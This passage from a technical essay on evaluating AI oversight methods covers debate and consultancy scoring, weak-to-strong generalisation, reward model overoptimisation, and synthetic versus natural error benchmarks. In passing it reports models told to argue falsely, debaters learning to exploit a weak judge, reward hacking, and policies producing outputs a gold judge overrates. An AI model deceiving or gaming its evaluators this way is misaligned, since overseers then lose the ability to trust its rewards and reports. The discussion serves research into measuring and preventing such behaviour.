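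They propose measuring how much a scheme rewards honesty. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is the reward for arguing for the true answer minus the reward for arguing for the false one:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is −0.22 − (−0.51), or 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

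In this example, the judge believes the agent whether or not it is honest, so accuracy is 50% if the agent lies half the time, but honesty still earns the agent more. In a second scheme, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.55 when the agent is honest and 0.45 when it lies. The judge leans towards the right answer in both runs, so accuracy is 100%, but the ASD is only 0.20. The first scheme has the higher ASD and the second has the higher judge accuracy. ASD seems the better guide for training, where the agent responds to the reward. Judge accuracy seems better for catching the lies of a model that will not be trained further.

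Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several schemes on 100 GSM8K questions, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$, which ranges from −2 to 2.

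| Scheme | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the judge alone is small, corresponding to an average probability on the right answer of about 0.85 rather than 0.81, and 100 questions may be too few to establish a difference of that size. The low scores for consultancy are much clearer. The researchers conclude that a judge who asks questions is easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did far better. But the instructions also differed, because the consultant was told that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, while the other agents were told to expect an opponent.

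ASD in its squared-error form is also closer to the old measure than the criticism implies. If an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, the judge's average probability on the right answer is ½ + ASD/4, so the two measures rank schemes in the same order. The main advantage of ASD is that it doesn't require an assumption about how often an agent will lie.

Every ASD result depends on models that lie on instruction. A model told to defend a false answer may do so less skilfully than one rewarded for deception during training. $p_{\text{false}}$ would then be too low, and the scheme would look safer than it is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also reporting the worst result over all questions, because an average can hide rare cases in which lying scores higher than telling the truth.

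Training with debate tests the incentive more directly. Carro and colleagues cite two such experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback did.

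### Performance gap recovered

Another way to evaluate weak supervision is to measure how much a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure for this. An evaluator trains a small model on true labels, trains a large model on the small model's labels, and trains another copy of the large model on true labels as a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR), as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, is

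$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 40%, the large model trained on its labels 65% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 25/40, or 62.5%. The ratio puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale, but it becomes unstable when the ceiling model's score is close to the small model's.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) contains an example with a mathematics model. The weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%, a gap of only 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changes PGR by about 12 points. Ordinary weak-to-strong training reached 16.8%, for a PGR of 66%, and the best of 20 variants reached 21.8%, for a PGR of 127%.

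The scores differ by multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests the test had 500 problems. With that many, the 16.8% score has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the PGR could be anywhere from about 26% to 106%, even if the other two scores were exact. With a gap of 41 points, the same margin would move the PGR by only 8 points either way. A PGR above 100% may also just mean that the ceiling model did badly by chance or was poorly trained. Here the best variant beat the ceiling model by 2.2 points, or 11 problems, after 20 attempts.

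Averaging the ratio over tasks makes the problem worse. Suppose training recovers 15 points of a 30-point gap on one task, a PGR of 50%, and gains 3 points on a 1-point gap on another, a PGR of 300%. The average PGR is 175%, although training gained 18 points across gaps totaling 31 points, or 58%. Evaluators should report all three scores with their intervals, and include the ratio only for tasks where the gap is several times larger than its standard error.

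## Synthetic benchmarks and whether their results carry over to real tasks

Human labels are expensive and natural errors are hard to find, so researchers often use *synthetic benchmarks*. These are tests whose labels, errors or tasks come from a program, a model or a deliberate edit rather than from real use.

| Manufactured part | What the evaluator gains | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a gold reward model in place of people | Any number of consistent labels, with the truth known by construction | Human disagreement, human mistakes, and the gap between what people choose and what they want |
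| Errors inserted into good outputs | Control over the kind, number and position of errors | The natural mix of errors and the circumstances in which models make them |
| Tasks from a program that knows the answers | Exact verdicts, control over difficulty, and an endless supply of new problems | The variety and ambiguity of real work |

A synthetic benchmark can help a developer choose between reward models or supervision schemes as long as it ranks them in the same order as tests on real outputs would, even if every score is 20 points too high.

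### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger, which takes a very large number of labels. They got these labels from a gold reward model instead of people. The model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 on human preferences. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

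They measured the strength of optimisation by the *KL divergence* from the starting policy, which is zero if the output probabilities have not changed and grows as they move apart. For best-of-N they used the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

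with separate values of α and β for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The table shows two invented proxies with α = 1.

| N | Gain in gold score, β = 0.25 | Gain in gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
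| 148 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the first proxy, quality peaks at about 150 candidates, and choosing among 60,000 loses a third of the maximum gain. Halving β doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

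Larger proxies did better. In best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly than increasing the proxy's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

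A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a developer can't use one method's peak to decide when to stop the other. Penalising divergence had only the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

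*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, such as DPO. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192.

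This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data brings a slightly smaller improvement. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 0.42, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34.

For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, but $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0%. The square root fitted better in the tests on larger proxies. The experiment more clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$, which explained only 57%. Aouad and colleagues also derived the rule from a simple theoretical model, which gives some reason to prefer it.

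They increased the amount of data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. Human preference datasets usually have far fewer comparisons per prompt, so the same total number of comparisons might be more or less useful there. They leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a similar set-up to test a remedy, which was to train five copies of a proxy with different random seeds and combine their scores. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

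Suppose the five copies score one answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all give a second answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2, because one copy badly overrates it. If we use the lowest score instead, the second answer wins by 1.2 to 0.9. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer scores 1.08 and loses to the second, which still scores 1.2 because its variance is zero.

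In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, overoptimisation was prevented both by using the lowest score from the ensemble of reward models and by penalising variance among their scores. Using the plain average did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the initial model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

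### What the gold model leaves out

People sometimes prefer an output that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. In their experiment the gold score is the truth by definition, so they could not observe this kind of overoptimisation. They consider this the main limitation of their work.

The gold model and the proxies were also all versions of GPT-3. A small model may imitate a larger one from the same family more easily than it imitates people, in which case overoptimisation could begin earlier with human labels.

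Random label flips also imitate human error poorly. If most annotators favour confident answers, all five members of an ensemble will learn the same preference, and taking the lowest of their scores will give no protection against it. The ensemble results are good evidence about errors that differ between copies, but weak evidence about errors in the labels that all the copies share. Wen and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels have the same limitation. Lightman and colleagues' model-labelled experiment could not reveal mistakes that people make but their large model does not.

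Finally, a policy can learn to exploit the gold model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write outputs that the gold judge also overrated. Once this happens, a rising gold score is no longer evidence that quality is improving.

The rise and fall in quality has appeared with more than one gold model and several optimisation methods, so it will probably appear with human labels too, but the position of the peak is much less certain. A developer who plans to use N = 1,000 could have people compare the outputs selected at N = 10, 100 and 1,000, which takes far fewer labels than fitting a full curve.

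### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested the same models on inserted and natural bugs, including CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they trained to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs by editing ChatGPT's answers and described each bug they added. The contractors tried to insert bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault.

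Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, which is odds of at least 4 to 1. The rate fell to 63% on natural bugs (95% interval about 58% to 67%), or odds of about 1.7 to 1.

The human critiques may explain part of the fall, since a person had already found every bug in the natural set. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the test with inserted bugs was closer to its training data.

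Two models also ranked differently on inserted and natural bugs. A version of CriticGPT without its final search step caught more inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. However, catching bugs and being comprehensive are not the same measure, and ChatGPT had more training. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT did better on both sets. Training on inserted bugs therefore helped with natural ones, but the test on inserted bugs did not reliably show which model was better.

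Results were worse on difficult programming contest problems. Contractors saw two programs, one correct and one that had failed its tests, and had to pick the correct one. Critiques from an early model did not significantly help them. The errors occurred naturally, and the researchers had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, so the problems were probably near the limit of what the critic could judge.

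The natural set is itself a biased sample, because it contains only bugs that somebody noticed. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it raised a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. A test built from bugs that raters reported would leave out the errors they missed, which may include some of the most important.

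### Manufactured errors in reasoning

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested process reward models on synthetic errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include specific kinds of error, which gave 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes correct. The table shows some of the F1-based scores.

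| Kind of error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Skywork-PRM-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.4 | 56.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing conditions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 81.6 |
| Contradictions between steps | 71.1 | 67.1 | 85.0 |
| False statements | 73.7 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
| All categories | 68.2 | 65.1 | 83.8 |

The Qwen model has the higher overall score, but the much smaller Skywork model scores higher on redundant steps and circular reasoning. The overall ranking therefore depends on how common each kind of error is. Song and colleagues included about 750 problems for each of eight kinds of error, which makes the comparison between kinds fair, but this even mix is unlikely to match the mix in real solutions.

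ProcessBench has a more realistic mix of errors than PRMBench because its errors occur naturally, but it doesn't separate them by type. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, even though they may be correct. A reward model trained to judge correctness wouldn't be expected to reject such steps, so a low redundancy score on PRMBench doesn't imply that the model would miss a false step on ProcessBench.

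*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains both natural and manufactured errors, with experts' notes on what is wrong. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, including Lojban, an invented language. A model first judges whether a solution is flawed and then has to identify the flaw. The table gives the best model's result on three of the datasets.

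| Dataset | Source of errors | F1 for the verdict | Flaws correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Natural errors by language models | 0.94 | 80% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | Flawed solutions generated by language models | 0.87 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Flaws written by experts | 0.80 | 69% |

F1 was highest here on the natural errors, so manufactured errors aren't always easier to detect. But the datasets also differ in subject and in the share of correct solutions, which affects F1, so the table can't isolate the effect of inserting errors.

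Readers can use the experts' notes to spot correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. In one programming subset, the arguments reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of these arguments, and the human baseline was 26%. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors is partly artificial and may differ from the errors of deceptive models or models trained to debate.

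### When covering the natural errors is not enough

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) made the inserted errors more realistic but still found a large difference. They trained three small language models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. To try to teach the models to correct their own errors, they inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions, each followed by a statement that the step was a mistake and then the correct step.

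The artificial multiplication errors were checked for realism against 100 of each model's own wrong solutions. For the first wrong step in each solution, 10,000 artificial errors were drawn. At least one exactly matched the model's own error in 95% to 99% of cases.

The trained models nevertheless did much worse on natural errors. In multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The Qwen model recognised 78% of natural errors, down from 100%, but corrected only 40%, down from 99%. When it failed to correct an error, it often repeated the same wrong step. The largest fall was in Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition rate dropped from 94% to 8%. Wu and colleagues did not report a coverage test for that task.

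Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

One likely explanation is that the errors were inserted at random steps. A model can usually work out the right result at such a step and detect that the written one differs. Its own errors occur at steps where it tends to judge the wrong result correct, so checking the step tends to produce the same answer. The coverage test checked only whether the right errors were available, not whether they occurred at steps that are difficult for the model.

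In this experiment, models check their own work. The same steps may not be difficult for a separate verifier, so the gap could be smaller. The gap would probably be larger for a verifier from the generator's own family than for an unrelated one, since related models tend to share mistakes.

### Generated tasks with exact answers

Egashira and colleagues used generated arithmetic problems to study errors in verifiers. A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these problems and compute their answers, so the researchers could add a chosen pattern of errors to a perfect verifier and measure true accuracy throughout training.

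Random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers mostly just slowed learning, while systematic acceptance of wrong answers caused accuracy to plateau below its normal level or collapse. The outcome depended on the feature that triggered the acceptance. If outputs with the feature were initially correct more often than other outputs, accuracy tended to plateau. If the feature was common and correlated with wrong answers, accuracy tended to collapse. Rare features that correlated with wrong answers mostly faded during training.

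In one comparison, one verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one in either direction, and another accepted them on only one side. The second verifier made fewer errors at first, and so had a higher J, but training with it gave worse results, especially for one of the two policies. Using the exact checker on every tenth step prevented most of the damage from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

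Results with natural verifiers have varied. Zhang trained a small language model on 250 programming tasks, once with their original tests as the reward and once with a much larger set of generated tests. Systematic errors in the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the model trained with those tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the generated tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow during training.

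The results may differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because the accepted programs had no common feature for the policy to learn. In the largest group Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang found similar results with two other model families, but all the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted only 400 steps. A stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might find something to exploit.

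Training did collapse with other natural verifiers. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten runs with a language-model judge collapsed on mathematics problems. They conclude that the outcome depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce the verifier's errors. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

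The arithmetic experiments therefore identified effects that also occur with natural verifiers. But because the researchers chose the error patterns, a developer can't use the experiments to predict which effect a particular verifier will have. To find out, the developer has to examine the verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs. For programming tests, this can take fairly little work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training, and the tasks where the original tests accepted the most wrong programs were largely the ones where wrong programs later earned rewards (a Spearman correlation of 0.80).

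### How the mix of errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer is choosing between two supervision schemes, C and D. Errors in the outputs are either slips, such as a wrong sign, or omissions, such as a case missing from a proof. Slips make up 80% of the errors on the synthetic test, because they are easy to insert, but only 30% of the errors in real outputs.

| | Scheme C | Scheme D |
|---|---|---|
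| Slips caught | 90% | 70% |
| Omissions caught | 30% | 60% |
| All errors caught, synthetic test (80% slips) | 78% | 68% |
| All errors caught, real outputs (30% slips) | 48% | 63% |

C leads D by 10 points on the synthetic test and trails it by 15 on real outputs, although neither scheme has changed. D's lead in percentage points is 30 − 50$s$, where $s$ is the share of errors that are slips. The two schemes are equal when 60% of errors are slips, so the developer only needs to know whether the share in real outputs is above or below 60%.

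This calculation assumes that each scheme catches natural errors of a given kind as often as inserted ones. Wu and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. If D caught 60% of inserted omissions but only 35% of natural ones, it would catch 45.5% of all errors in real outputs, and C would be slightly better after all.

### Testing whether a ranking carries over

The developer should start by having experts classify the real errors in a random sample of the generator's outputs, because user complaints would include only the errors that users noticed. Suppose 30 of 100 errors are slips. The 95% Wilson interval for their share is 22% to 40%, well below the 60% at which the ranking changes.

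The developer then reweights the synthetic results by these shares. D leads by 19 points if slips make up 22% of errors, and by 10 if they make up 40%, so uncertainty about the mix doesn't affect the choice as long as the detection rates carry over. If the test has no inserted errors that correspond to a common kind of natural error, reweighting can't correct for that, and the developer has to add errors of that kind.

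The developer can check the detection rates by running both schemes on the 100 natural errors. Suppose D alone catches 32, C alone catches 17, and the schemes agree on the other 51. D leads by 15 points. If the schemes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, according to McNemar's test. This supports D, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points. Detecting a true lead of 15 points with 80% power would take about 160 natural errors, by the earlier formula for paired comparisons.

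A fair test also needs correct outputs, because a scheme that rejects everything would catch every error. Some of the correct outputs should contain harmless edits made in the same way as the inserted errors. If a scheme rejects these more often than unedited correct ones, it may be responding to signs of editing.

With more than two schemes, the developer can report the rank correlation between the synthetic and natural results. Resampling whole problems gives a confidence interval for that correlation, but only for the schemes tested. To generalize to other schemes, the developer needs Fisher's interval instead, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.8 across eight independent schemes.
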